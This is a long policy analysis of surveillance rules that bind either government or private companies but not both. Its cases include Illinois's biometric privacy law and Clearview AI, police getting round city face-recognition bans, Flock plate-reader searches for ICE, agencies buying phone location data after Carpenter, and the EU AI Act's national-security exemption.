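Outsiders can count some uses of face recognition and licence-plate readers, which they can seldom do for secret exploits, because police departments must release many of their records on request. Legislators have also regulated companies and government differently. In 2008 Illinois restricted companies but exempted its own agencies, and from 2019 a number of cities restricted their police but mostly left companies alone. These laws are close to natural experiments, which would let researchers compare a group whose rules changed with one whose rules didn't, but hardly anyone counted searches before the rules took effect.

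### The Illinois act

Face recognition software measures a face in a photograph, turns the measurements into a string of numbers called a faceprint, and looks for the closest matches in a database. When the Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), legislators were more concerned with fingerprints than faces. Companies had chosen the state to test fingerprint payments in grocery stores, petrol stations and school cafeterias, and legislators worried that a person can replace a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face, but not photographs themselves.

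Section 15 contains the main duties. Before a company collects a faceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. It must destroy the faceprint once the purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last contact, whichever comes first. The company may never sell the faceprint, and may disclose it only with consent, to complete a financial transaction the person asked for, when another law requires it, or under a valid warrant or subpoena. A shop that has scanned a customer's face therefore can't give the faceprint to a detective who simply asks for it. By contrast, the Stored Communications Act lets an internet company give customer records to private buyers but not to the government.

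Under section 20, anyone harmed can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method count as one violation. These sums add up when a company has millions of users. Facebook agreed in 2020 to pay $650 million to settle a class action over software that suggested names for faces in photos. In November 2021 it announced it would delete more than a billion people's faceprints.

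The duties in Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act apply only to a "private entity", which section 10 defines to exclude courts and state and local agencies. Section 25(e) also exempts contractors while they work for a state or local agency. An Illinois police department can therefore scan faces without consent, or hire a company to do it. An earlier version of the bill would have required public agencies to write retention policies too, but legislators dropped that requirement before passage.

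Nobody has published the two figures needed to calculate a leakage rate for the Act, which are the fall in private collection of faceprints in Illinois and the growth in collection by exempt agencies and their contractors. Facebook's deletion suggests that the fall in private collection was large. Little of that collection is likely to have moved to government, because police had no use for software that labels people in personal photos. Police wanted a search engine for strangers' faces, which one company was already selling.

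### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, copies photographs from public websites, makes faceprints from them, and sells searches of the resulting database. In May 2020 the ACLU and several Illinois groups, including organisations for sex workers and survivors of sexual exploitation, sued it for taking faceprints without consent. Clearview relied on the contractor exemption in section 25(e). A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2021, and the parties settled in 2022. The settlement left open whether the exemption protects a company that builds its database before it finds government customers.

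The ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its database nationwide, unless the access meets the Illinois act's requirements or fits one of its exemptions. It also bars access for government employees acting on their own, which ended the company's free trials for officers whose departments didn't know about them. Illinois state and local agencies lost access for five years from the court's order of 11 May 2022. But the agreement preserves Clearview's right to work for federal agencies, including those in Illinois, and for police in every other state. The company promised to delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped selling to private customers, but it could make them again for government work.

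Clearview's lawyer, Lee Wolosky, called the settlement with the ACLU "a huge win" and said the company would make no changes to its business model, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. The settlement left most of Clearview's revenue intact, because the company had already limited its main product to law enforcement. Gizmodo Australia put its reported American customers at about 2,000 publicly funded agencies. Still, the ACLU had used one state's law to win a national ban on private sales, which Clearview cannot undo by changing its strategy later.

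The private route had mostly closed before the settlement, so the settlement caused little of the fall. Estimating the leakage rate would require Clearview's logs of searches by each type of customer before and after it withdrew from the private market, but Clearview has not published those logs. Its customers might not be able to supply this data, since federal auditors found in 2021 that most agencies using outside face recognition systems did not track which ones their staff used.

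### City bans and borrowed searches

In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments from using face recognition. Section 19B.2(d) of the San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for a department to obtain, keep, access or use the technology on city-issued software or devices, or any information obtained from it. A department that receives such information unintentionally does not break the law if it did not request the information and reports it in an annual filing. The ban does not apply to businesses. Twenty-one cities or counties and the state of Vermont had restricted police use by 2024, according to an industry count in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*.

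The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 of these laws and found six cities where officials said police could still use results from someone else's search. Pittsburgh's ordinance expressly exempts databases and technology run by other government entities, and one councilman voted for it while complaining that it would not stop face recognition at all. A police spokesman in Madison, Wisconsin, said officers could use face recognition provided by businesses. The police chief in Northampton, Massachusetts, said officers there could use it if businesses or other agencies provided it, but an ACLU lawyer, Chad Marlow, argued that the city's law forbade officers to spend any working time on the technology.

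San Francisco's police have given the most detailed account of breaking a ban. In a letter to the city's legislators, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) admitted that two officers had made four requests for face recognition searches in 2020 and 2021 to the Daly City police and to a fusion centre, an office where federal, state and local police share information. None produced a match. The first request came ten months after the ban took effect, and the department did not train its officers on the law until September 2020. An officer investigating a stabbing sent the last two requests in June 2021, and another officer later recognised the suspect. The department had told all officers in a bulletin five months earlier that they could not use results from outside agencies either, so poor training doesn't explain those two requests.

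The counts differ slightly. *The Washington Post* found at least five requests by San Francisco officers, which matches the letter if the letter's second request, about two incidents, counts twice. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* gives six admitted violations. Another case in 2020 was harder to classify. San Francisco police circulated a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun, and the fusion centre sent back a name from its own face recognition software without being asked to use it. The police said several officers had already recognised him. The Electronic Frontier Foundation requested 11 categories of documents about the case and, by its account, received a single email. The city's public-records appeals body later ruled that police had broken the records law.

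Officers in Austin, Texas, had more success. The *Post* found that they made 13 requests to police in Leander, a suburb with no ban, and some led to arrests. Austin officers emailed photos to David Wilson, a Leander officer, who ran them through his department's Clearview account and emailed back the results. Clearview forbade customers to share accounts, but Wilson shared only the results. According to PetaPixel's *Police Are Getting Around Legally Banned Facial Recognition* (2024), reporters learned of this from anonymous sources and from police documents they got through public-records requests.

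Eighteen known requests is a small number for two large cities, but it is a minimum, because officers who break a rule have little reason to record it. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, told the *Post* that police were "using it but not saying they are using it". The leakage rate would compare these requests with the drop in searches that officers ran themselves. San Francisco's police said in 2019 that they did not use face recognition, according to Police Magazine. If so, the ban stopped no existing searches, and the rate is undefined because its denominator is zero. Austin has no published count of searches from before its ban. No study has collected the search logs of neighbouring agencies, where the missing requests would appear.

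The bans probably kept police face searches well below what they would otherwise have been, because an officer who must ask someone in the next town will search less often than one who has the software. But enforcement is weak. According to 48 Hills (2025), a San Francisco news site, a resident can sue only after notifying the city of a violation and giving it 30 days to fix the problem. Secure Justice, a nonprofit, sued in 2024 over the face recognition requests and dozens of alleged failures to give required notices.

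### A private network in New Orleans

In New Orleans, a private supplier began using live face recognition on its own initiative when police could not. A 2022 city ordinance let police use face recognition in some investigations but not as a "surveillance tool", which ruled out live systems that pick people out as they walk past a camera. The same year, Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded in 2009 by former officer Bryan Lagarde, added live face recognition. According to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans* (2025), the group collects video from more than 5,000 cameras on the property of businesses and residents. About 200 of these cameras compare passing faces with "hot lists" of around 250 people, some wanted by police and others chosen by Lagarde.

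The system sent alerts to officers' phones from early 2023 to April 2025. At least 34 arrests followed, and the police reported none of them in the quarterly filings that the ordinance requires, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. Police Superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick paused the alerts that April, weeks before the *Post* revealed them. She likes the technology but thinks the city should run it, since "you cannot control your privacy concerns through private enterprise". A bar owner who changes his mind can unplug the camera, which Lagarde argues makes his network more accountable than a public one, but people walking past have no such choice.

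The pause was partial at best. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained through records requests. In November 2025 officers were still sending Lagarde photos of suspects to find. When Wollenweber complained, the department answered that sending a photo was not a "use" of face recognition. Lagarde's group is not covered by the public-records law, so Wollenweber could learn only what appeared in police emails.

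This is the clearest case of a private operator using a capability that police are banned from using, but the ordinance may not have caused it. Lagarde built the camera network more than a decade earlier, when the police were short of staff, and he says he added live recognition to cope with the volume of video. A leakage rate cannot be calculated because police had run no live searches, which leaves no baseline for how many they would have run without the ordinance. Some residents also prefer the private network. Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana said a proposal for a city-run system had stalled for fear that state or federal officials would take it over.

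### The 2020 pauses and Portland's ban

In June 2020, after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large companies restricted their sales of face recognition. IBM told Congress it would stop offering general-purpose face recognition. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the suspension indefinitely. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress regulated it, which Congress has not done.

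The police lost little, because none of the three was a major supplier. Microsoft said it had not sold face recognition to American police, and Amazon's best-known police customer was a sheriff's office in Oregon. Most departments bought from specialists such as NEC, Idemia, Rank One Computing and DataWorks Plus, or subscribed to Clearview. When the FBI published photos of the people who stormed the Capitol in January 2021, Miami's police assigned two detectives to run them through Clearview. Measuring whether the pauses moved any searches to these vendors would require each vendor's search counts for 2019 to 2021, which none has released. The pauses stopped so few searches that even an accurate estimate of the share that moved would not be very informative. IBM's restraint did not cover every government, and in 2023 it won a contract to build a biometric matching system for Britain's Home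 Office.

Amazon had limited police use of its face recognition but not business use. When Portland, Oregon, proposed to restrict both in 2020, Amazon lobbied the city for the first time and spent $12,000, The Markup reported. An association of Oregon banks wanted permission to use face recognition to give police evidence of robberies. That September, Portland banned face recognition by police and in restaurants, shops and other places open to the public, except where other laws require it. The ban stopped these businesses from running searches and giving police the results, which Madison had still allowed. In the European Union's later AI Act, by contrast, the strictest limits on live face recognition apply to police.

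### Flock Safety's network

The stricter rules on licence-plate readers often bind state and local police but not federal agents, while Flock Safety's network connects them all. The company sells cameras that record the plate, make and colour of every passing vehicle. Police departments that buy them can share the data, so an officer in Texas can search cameras in Illinois, usually without a warrant. Flock and its competitors don't publish the locations of their cameras, but volunteers had mapped 133,607 plate readers by August 2026, about 82% of them Flock's, according to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?* (2026).

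In 2023 Illinois barred its police from sharing plate data with officers investigating out-of-state abortions or people's immigration status. ICE had no contract with Flock. But in May 2025 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported more than 4,000 lookups that local officers around the country had made at the request of federal agents, as a favour to them, or with a possible immigration purpose. The lookups appeared in search logs that researchers had obtained through a records request to the police in Danville, Illinois. Officers had to type a reason for each search, and typical reasons were "ICE WARRANT" and "illegal immigration". The lookups ran from 1 June 2024 to 5 May 2025, according to Reason's *Illinois Cops Gave ICE Access to More Than 5,000 Surveillance Cameras Nationwide*.

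Illinois Secretary of State Alexi Giannoulias began an audit that June after reports that Texas police had searched cameras nationwide for a woman who had had an abortion, according to Axios' *U.S. Customs and Border Protection accesses Illinois license plate data* (2025). His staff sampled 12 local agencies and found that Flock was also giving Customs and Border Protection direct access through a pilot programme that Flock's own leaders did not know about, his office told Wednesday Journal (*State says Flock Safety broke the law*, 2025). 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* reported records from three police departments showing that border agents regularly searched over 80,000 cameras. One of the departments had not realised it was sharing data with the agency.

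Giannoulias said Flock had broken state law, though he did not say that border agents were looking for immigrants. The company paused all its federal pilots. It conceded that its compliance procedures had been too weak but disputed his legal conclusion (Adams, 2025, *Hundreds of police departments use camera company accused of breaking state law*). Senator Ron Wyden later disclosed in a letter that the Secret Service, the Navy's criminal investigators and a division of ICE had also had access. The ICE division had run nearly 200 searches, far fewer than local officers had run for federal or immigration purposes.

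California had a similar problem. In a 2025 letter to San Francisco's police chief, *San Francisco Police Department Failure to Comply with California Privacy Law*, the ACLU and EFF complained that his department had reportedly let out-of-state agencies search its plate database directly, in violation of state law. They said officers had marked at least 19 of those searches as related to ICE.

Flock says it now blocks immigration searches in states that forbid them and lets its customers decide elsewhere, but immigration searches have continued. In January 2026, officers of Florida's wildlife agency, who usually deal with boating and endangered species, ran 38 searches marked "immigration", each across more than 5,000 camera networks. 404 Media's *Wildlife Conservation Police Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE* found the searches in an audit file from Ball State University in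 Indiana, whose campus cameras were among those used. Governor Ron DeSantis had enrolled nearly 800 of the agency's officers in a federal programme that gives local police some immigration powers. An officer with these powers and a local login can search for ICE without being asked. Giaritelli's *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (2026) reports that more than 2,300 police departments were assisting ICE by August 2026.

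Dividing the growth in local searches by the fall in federal pilot searches would not reliably show how much searching moved from one route to the other. The first 4,000 lookups came before Flock paused the pilots, so the pause can't have caused them. The audit files also can't be compared over time, because each one lists only searches that reached a particular customer's cameras. Danville's log from 2025 and Ball State's from 2026 therefore cover different parts of the network.

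The rules have also changed what officers write down. Suppose officers log 400 immigration searches in a month, and only 100 after the software restricts the word "immigration". If 250 of the missing searches are now logged as "investigation", the true fall is 50, not 300. Something like this seems to be happening. Flock has made its audit entries vaguer, and authorities have advised officers to give reasons that are "as vague as permissible", according to 404 Media. Wilkins (2026) reported in *ICE Is Spiking Its Use of Flock Cameras to Apprehend Immigrants* that Marlow has seen searches with the reason "LOL". Record-keeping was also poor outside immigration cases. City auditors in Austin found that some officers gave unclear or invalid reasons for plate searches, according to Austin Monitor's *Audit flags oversight gaps in APD license plate reader pilot* (2025).

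Flock announced further auditing controls in August 2026. Duffy (2026), in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls*, linked them to fears of police misuse. Some cities had already ended their contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). A city that takes its cameras down removes its own drivers from the network, which no software setting can guarantee. But ICE has other suppliers. Stanley (2025) noted in *I'm Hearing About More Pushback Against Flock* that by 2019 ICE was using a plate-reader system run by Motorola. Flock now advertises itself as the only major plate-reader company without a contract with the Department of Homeland Security.

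## Government purchases of location data, 2018 to 2024

A phone logs its position all day, indoors and out, whereas a plate reader records a car only where someone has put up a camera. Phone carriers know which cell site each phone connects to, and advertising firms collect more exact coordinates from apps. In June 2018 the Supreme Court required police to get a warrant for the carriers' records, but by then federal agencies were already buying the advertising firms' records.

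### Timothy Carpenter's phone

In 2011 police arrested four men over a string of robberies at Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores in the Detroit area. One confessed and gave the FBI the names of 15 accomplices, including Timothy Carpenter, and some of their phone numbers. Prosecutors got Carpenter's location records with court orders under section 2703(d) of the Stored Communications Act, which requires less than probable cause. MetroPCS supplied 127 days of records and Sprint supplied two days from when the phone was roaming in Ohio, for a total of 12,898 location points. An FBI agent used the points to draw maps that placed the phone near four of the robberies, and a judge sentenced Carpenter to more than 100 years in prison.

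The Court held, by five votes to four, that the government had carried out a search and should have had a warrant. Chief Justice Roberts, whose opinion is reprinted in FindLaw's *Carpenter v. United States*, declined to extend *Miller* and *Smith* to these records. Those decisions had relied partly on how little the records revealed, he wrote, and cheques and dialled numbers revealed far less than a log of everywhere a person had been. He added that phone users did not really volunteer the log, because modern life requires a phone and a phone generates the records just by being switched on. Carriers kept the records on every customer for up to five years, so police could retrace the movements of someone they had no reason to suspect at the time.

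The seven-day threshold came from the order prosecutors used to request seven days of records from Sprint, which produced only two. In a footnote, Roberts held that seven days was enough to count as a search and left open whether a shorter period would be. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, called it illogical to protect a week of rough locations when police could still get months of card and phone call records without a warrant. The threshold has mattered less since the Supreme Court ruled on two hours of data in *Chatrie*.

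Roberts called the decision narrow and said it did not extend to live tracking, "tower dumps" of every phone that connected to one cell site, security cameras, or collection for foreign affairs or national security. Police could still act without a warrant in emergencies. The dissenters raised further questions, such as how the ruling would affect subpoenas for documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Takes Fourth Amendment Case about Cell Phone Location Data*. The majority did not discuss police buying the records. Roberts mentioned only that carriers often sold location data to brokers in aggregated form, without identifying individuals. Carpenter stayed in prison because an appeals court ruled in 2019 that the agents had relied on the court orders in good faith.

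### From app to agency

The advertisers' records start with an app that has permission to use the phone's location, such as one for weather or prayer times. Its developer may have installed a software development kit, a package of code from a location company that sends the phone's coordinates back to that company. Alternatively, the app may sell advertising space by auction. For each space, it sends bidders a description of the phone, often including its location, and a bidder can keep the description even if it loses. Either way, the record contains a time, a latitude and longitude, and the phone's advertising ID, a code that lets marketers recognise the same device, but it does not include a name.

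An aggregator then combines records from many apps. Gravy Analytics, a Virginia company, bought its data from suppliers that included other aggregators, and said it handled more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It sold the data to marketers and other brokers, along with lists of devices grouped by their owners' apparent habits. The lists had about 1,100 labels, for interests such as golf and traits such as pregnancy or political party.

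Vendors make the bulk data usable for investigators. Venntel, a subsidiary of Gravy, got all its location data from its parent and sold only to public sector customers, including government contractors, according to a Federal Trade Commission analysis. A customer could draw a boundary around a building, list the phones that had been inside, and see where else any one of them had gone. Babel Street, another Virginia company, sold a similar tool called Locate X. X-Mode Social collected data through its own code in other companies' apps and sold it to the military through defence contractors.

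Location data can be sold several times before it reaches an agency. In a letter to the Director of National Intelligence, Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, described the usual route: app developers sell to brokers, brokers sell to defence contractors, and the contractors sell to the government (Wyden 2024). Because of the gap in section 2702 for private buyers, this chain can begin lawfully even with a company that is barred from giving its records directly to the government.

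### Who bought the data

Customs and Border Protection signed contracts with Venntel worth more than $2 million in 2019 and 2020, and a renewal with Babel Street in 2020 cost nearly $3 million. The Secret Service paid Babel Street more than $600,000 for a year's access in 2019. *DHS is Circumventing Constitution by Buying Data* (Venkatesh and Yu, 2026) summarises the records behind these sums, which the ACLU obtained by suing the Department of Homeland Security. Records that the ACLU published in 2022 show that, over three days in 2018, Customs and Border Protection received about 113,654 location points, or 26 a minute, from what appeared to be one area of the Southwest. That is almost nine times as many points as prosecutors had on Carpenter, though spread over many phones.

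*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2020 that immigration and border officers had used the data to find people crossing the border unlawfully. In one case the data showed phones moving through what turned out to be a smugglers' tunnel from Mexico to a closed fried-chicken restaurant in San Luis, Arizona. Public accounts of the case in 2018 had begun with police stopping the restaurant owner's truck for a traffic violation, and the defendant, who did not know about the data purchase, could hardly have challenged it.

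The tax service's criminal investigators subscribed to Venntel in 2017 and 2018 but failed to locate any of the people they were looking for, the *Journal* reported. US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando units, bought Locate X for use overseas, the journalist Joseph Cox reported in *Vice* in November 2020. Cox also found that Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, sent data to X-Mode. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) told Congress that it paid another agency to buy location data for it.

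It is hard to say that *Carpenter* created this trade, because the tax service's subscription began before the ruling and brokers had built their databases for marketers. Still, *Carpenter* made bought data more attractive by ruling out the section 2703(d) order, until then an easy way to get someone's location history. Calculating a leakage rate would require comparing the fall in demands to carriers with the growth in searches of brokers' data. Some carriers publish counts of the demands they receive, but agencies seldom publish counts of their searches. Spending figures can't substitute for those counts, because a subscription costs the same whether an officer looks up one phone or ten thousand.

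### Buying is not compelling

Wyden had asked the DIA whether it read *Carpenter* as covering only data obtained through compulsory legal process. In a January 2021 memo the agency said yes, according to Szymanski, a US Army major who has written about the purchases. It wrote that it "does not construe the Carpenter decision to require a judicial warrant" for buying or using commercial data for intelligence purposes, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon spy agency buys US smartphone data without warrant, memo says*. It pointed out that the Court had not addressed bulk purchases for foreign intelligence, and said a Defense Department manual governed the practice instead.

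The memo relied on the difference between buying data and compelling its disclosure, and on Roberts's decision not to address national security. Officers building ordinary criminal cases can use only the first argument, which is weaker because the Court never limited the warrant requirement to compelled disclosure.

The DIA limited its own searches of Americans' location data. It received data for the whole world in one stream and moved the American points into a separate database, which analysts could search only with special permission. They had received that permission five times in two and a half years, according to Nextgov's *DIA Skips Warrants for U.S. Phone Location Data* (2021). That is a small number, and the agency deserves some credit for keeping count, but it had written these rules itself and could relax them without asking a judge.

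ICE's lawyers made a different argument. In a heavily redacted memo, they appear to distinguish bought data from the records in Carpenter because it comes with an advertising ID rather than a name or phone number. Venkatesh and Yu call this a distinction without a difference. The missing name matters somewhat at the moment of purchase, but hardly at all once an officer has tracked a phone to the house where it is kept overnight, which is often the reason for looking. A Gravy sales document that ICE received made the same point: "What you do and where you do it defines who you are." Homeland Security's privacy officer asked border officials to explain how they linked advertising IDs to people.

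In February 2021, after reviewing the IRS's subscription to location data, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration warned that courts might apply *Carpenter*'s reasoning to coordinates sold by marketers, particularly if officials could identify the phone's owner. He reasoned that phone users do not truly choose to share those coordinates.

### The intelligence agencies' own rules

Avril Haines, President Biden's Director of National Intelligence, told senators at her confirmation hearing in January 2021 that Americans should know when the government buys their data and under what authority, according to CyberScoop. Her advisory panel finished its report a year later, but her office did not publish it until June 2023. The panel found that the agencies' rules had not kept up with the market, because data that anyone could buy still counted as "publicly available". That category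 had few restrictions and dated from when it mostly meant sources such as newspapers and directories.

The panel recommended that the agencies catalogue what they buy, adopt common standards for buying and keeping it, and protect the most sensitive data more strictly, for example by filtering out or masking information on Americans. It did not call for warrants. It also said that bought data can protect privacy, because an analyst can use it to check whether an intercepted account belongs to a foreigner. Gilmore reasonably emphasizes this benefit, though it justifies a narrow use of the data rather than general permission to search it.

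In May 2024 Haines's office issued a Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information. It has special rules for "sensitive" data, meaning data likely to contain a substantial volume of identifying information about Americans, or more than a trivial amount about private matters such as their health, religion or politics. Before acquiring such data, an agency must record why it needs the data, where it came from and what privacy risks it carries, and get a senior official's approval. The agency must then restrict searches of the data and periodically reconsider whether to keep it. Haines's office promised a public report every two years.

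Under the framework, each agency decides whether a dataset counts as sensitive, which official approves the purchase and which safeguards are practicable. The framework bans no category of data and requires no approval from a judge or anyone else outside the executive branch. It covers only the 18 intelligence agencies, which leaves out the tax service, most of Homeland Security and every local police department. Wyden called it a step forward but objected that it contained no clear rules on what agencies could buy. It did not go as far as he had wanted in January, when he asked Haines to let agencies buy only data that consumers had knowingly agreed to have sold, and to purge the rest.

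Even basic facts about these purchases took years to become public. The Defense Department told Wyden in March 2021 which of its components were buying Americans' data, but refused to let him publish the answer, which was unclassified. He also learned that the NSA was buying records of Americans' internet use, and could make this public only after he held up the nomination of the agency's next director.

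### The orders against X-Mode and Venntel

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can stop a company from selling location data but can't stop an agency from buying it. In January 2024 it accused X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic, of selling data that could reveal visits to clinics, places of worship and domestic abuse shelters (FTC, 2024). The commission also alleged that X-Mode had failed to tell app users that government contractors would receive their locations for national security purposes (National Law Review, *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against Data Broker X-Mode*). In December it brought a similar case against Gravy and Venntel.

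All the companies settled without admitting the main allegations. The orders bar them from selling data on visits to sensitive places in the United States and require them to check that the phones' owners consented to the collection. The exceptions are in the definition of "location data", since most of the rules don't apply to information outside it. The table compares the definitions in the FTC's *Decision and Order* for X-Mode and its *Decision and Order* for Gravy and Venntel.

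| Use of the data | X-Mode order | Gravy and Venntel order |
|---|---|---|
| Federal national security, data collected abroad | Exempt | Exempt |
| Federal national security, data collected in the US | Covered | Exempt |
| Federal police responding to an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Covered | Exempt |
| Ordinary criminal investigation | Covered | Covered |

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) objected that the X-Mode exemption left part of the deception alleged in the complaint unaddressed. That exemption was much narrower than the one for Gravy and Venntel. Only places in the United States counted as "sensitive", so exempting data collected abroad left the ban on selling data about visits to clinics and churches more or less intact. The exemption for Gravy and Venntel removes that ban whenever a federal agency is pursuing national security, which the order defines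 to include "internal security" as well as terrorism and espionage. Venntel sold only to the public sector.

*Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2024) said that outside these exceptions the FBI, the tax service and others could no longer use Venntel to track people to church or the doctor without a warrant. This is true of routine criminal cases, but for terrorism cases, or anything an agency can plausibly call internal security, the order leaves the decision largely to the agency and the vendor. The exemption does not apply to the section on checking suppliers, which covers "all data that may reveal" a precise location instead of using the defined term. Gravy and Venntel must therefore stop selling data collected without consent, even to intelligence agencies.

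Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, doubted that the consent rules would work, because neither company dealt with the people whose phones it tracked. She would have focused on the companies that first collect the data. She also wrote that Fourth Amendment rights should not be for sale "under any circumstance", although she supported the national security exception. The commission approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025, according to FTC (2025). Reports of a data breach at Gravy had emerged days earlier, according to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data*. The orders bind only the companies that signed them, so an agency can still buy from another broker.

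### Is a purchase a search?

Rahbar argued in 2022 that buying location data violates *Carpenter*, and Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, also argued against warrantless purchases in *Government Purchases of Private Data* (2024). Critics of the practice say that if a man's movements are private when the FBI gets them from his phone company, they should also be private when it buys them from a broker. Bedoya compared the two kinds of record and concluded, "It's basically the same data." If anything, the broker's data is more revealing, since Carpenter's phone company could place him within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, while Gravy claimed to locate phones to within a metre.

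Sobel and Gilmore respond that a purchase is not state action. Sobel wrote that an agency buying data is "definitionally a mere market participant", a line Gilmore quotes. This argument holds for the broker's collection of the data but not for the agency's use of it, because the officer who searches the data is a government employee. In Carpenter, the phone companies had collected the records for their own business, as brokers do, and Roberts still held that the government conducted a search when it "accessed" them.

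Consent is a better way to distinguish these purchases from *Carpenter*. MetroPCS had to obey a court order, whereas a broker sells willingly, and the police may normally accept what a witness offers. But Roberts also wrote that a third party's possession of the records does not by itself defeat the customer's claim. The broker's consent would therefore have to override the privacy of someone the broker has never dealt with, and the Supreme Court has never held that it can.

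Gilmore also relies on cases about police technology. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that police had searched a house by pointing a heat-sensing camera at it, partly because the public did not generally use such cameras. Gilmore argues that anyone can buy data, and cites university researchers who bought records on American military personnel for as little as 12.5 cents each. That is good evidence that the market is open, but it doesn't show that the public can do what the agencies do. Venntel refused private customers, and a marketer who buys a list of golfers has little reason to track any of them to their homes.

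Gilmore concedes that the strongest argument for a warrant is the "mosaic" theory, under which collecting many individually harmless facts can amount to a search. Courts would then face the difficulty of deciding whether the search happens when an agency buys the data, combines it with other files or looks someone up. Looking someone up is the obvious choice, because that is when an officer first sees one person's movements. The DIA already required special permission for that step.

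She is more convincing when she says that most of what agencies buy is not location history. Browsing records and social media posts probably fall under the third-party doctrine, so even if courts fully accepted Rahbar and Tokson's position, much of the trade might continue.

Gilmore's policy argument is that Congress should restrict the brokers first because foreign governments can buy the same data. This argument became somewhat weaker in April 2024, when Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea or to companies they control. The Justice Department added its own restrictions that December. But Gilmore notes that the April law punishes only sellers, and an intelligence service could presumably buy through a front company.

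### The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act

A week before President Biden signed that law, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, 219 to 199. It would have barred police and intelligence agencies from obtaining customer records, or "illegitimately obtained information", from a third party "in exchange for anything of value". To get location data from a broker, an agency would have needed the same legal order it needs to get that data from a phone company. Because the ban applied to payment, it would not by itself have covered data that a company gave away.

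The White House strongly opposed the bill, objecting that foreign adversaries and private companies could still buy information that American agencies could not. Public opinion seemed to favour the bill's supporters. In a 2023 YouGov poll cited in POGO's *Closing the Data Broker Loophole*, 80% agreed that agencies should get warrants before buying such data. However, the question did not mention that this might hinder investigations, and the poll was publicised by Demand Progress, which campaigned for the change.

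The Senate never voted on the bill, so its sponsors had to start again in the next Congress. Congress had restricted data sales to foreign adversaries but not to U.S. agencies.

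## AI laws that bind one side and exempt the other, 2021 to 2026

The European Parliament approved the EU's AI Act five weeks before the US House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act. The American bill would have tightened the rules for agencies buying personal data and left private buyers alone. The AI Act puts most of its duties on companies and ordinary public bodies, and exempts armies and intelligence services. Governments have since written AI rules of both kinds, which are easiest to compare by whom each clause binds.

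### How national security left the AI Act

The European Commission's draft of April 2021 excluded AI systems made or used only for military purposes. National governments wanted a wider exclusion. According to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors, the French representative told the others on 18 November 2022 that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary and six other states later backed France. The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on legislation, adopted its position in December 2022. Its press release, *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), announced an explicit exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes.

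The last round of talks with the Parliament began on 6 December 2023. Negotiators worked through the night and reached the list of banned practices at about six in the morning. A Parliament source told reporters that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, as adopted, exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity". The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a private contractor that ranks suspects for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself. The Fourth Amendment, by contrast, binds anyone acting for the government but not a private party who does the same thing.

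Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a law researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argued in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that the exception, Article 2(3), conflicts with earlier rulings of the EU's Court of Justice. In a 2020 case about keeping phone and internet records, the court held that EU law's national security exception covers only what governments do themselves, so EU law applies when a government makes private companies do the work. Vogiatzoglou thinks a future ruling could narrow Article 2(3) to match.

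That may be too hopeful, because in the 2020 case governments were trying to escape a law that already covered the phone companies, whereas the AI Act's drafters chose not to cover these uses, and a legislature may regulate less than its treaties allow. The ruling does more to weaken the official justification for the exclusion. The Act's preamble bases the exclusion partly on the treaty rule that national security is each member state's sole responsibility, and the court has held that this rule does not extend to private suppliers.

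### What police may not do and shops may

Outside national security, several of the Act's clauses are stricter for the state than for companies. Article 5(1)(h) bans police from using live face recognition in places open to the public, except to find missing people or victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use needs prior approval from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and report each use to regulators. They can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it.

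The clause does not apply to a shop that scans customers' faces for its own purposes. The shop must instead comply with the EU's general data protection law, which usually requires explicit consent. The police can't rely on consent in this way.

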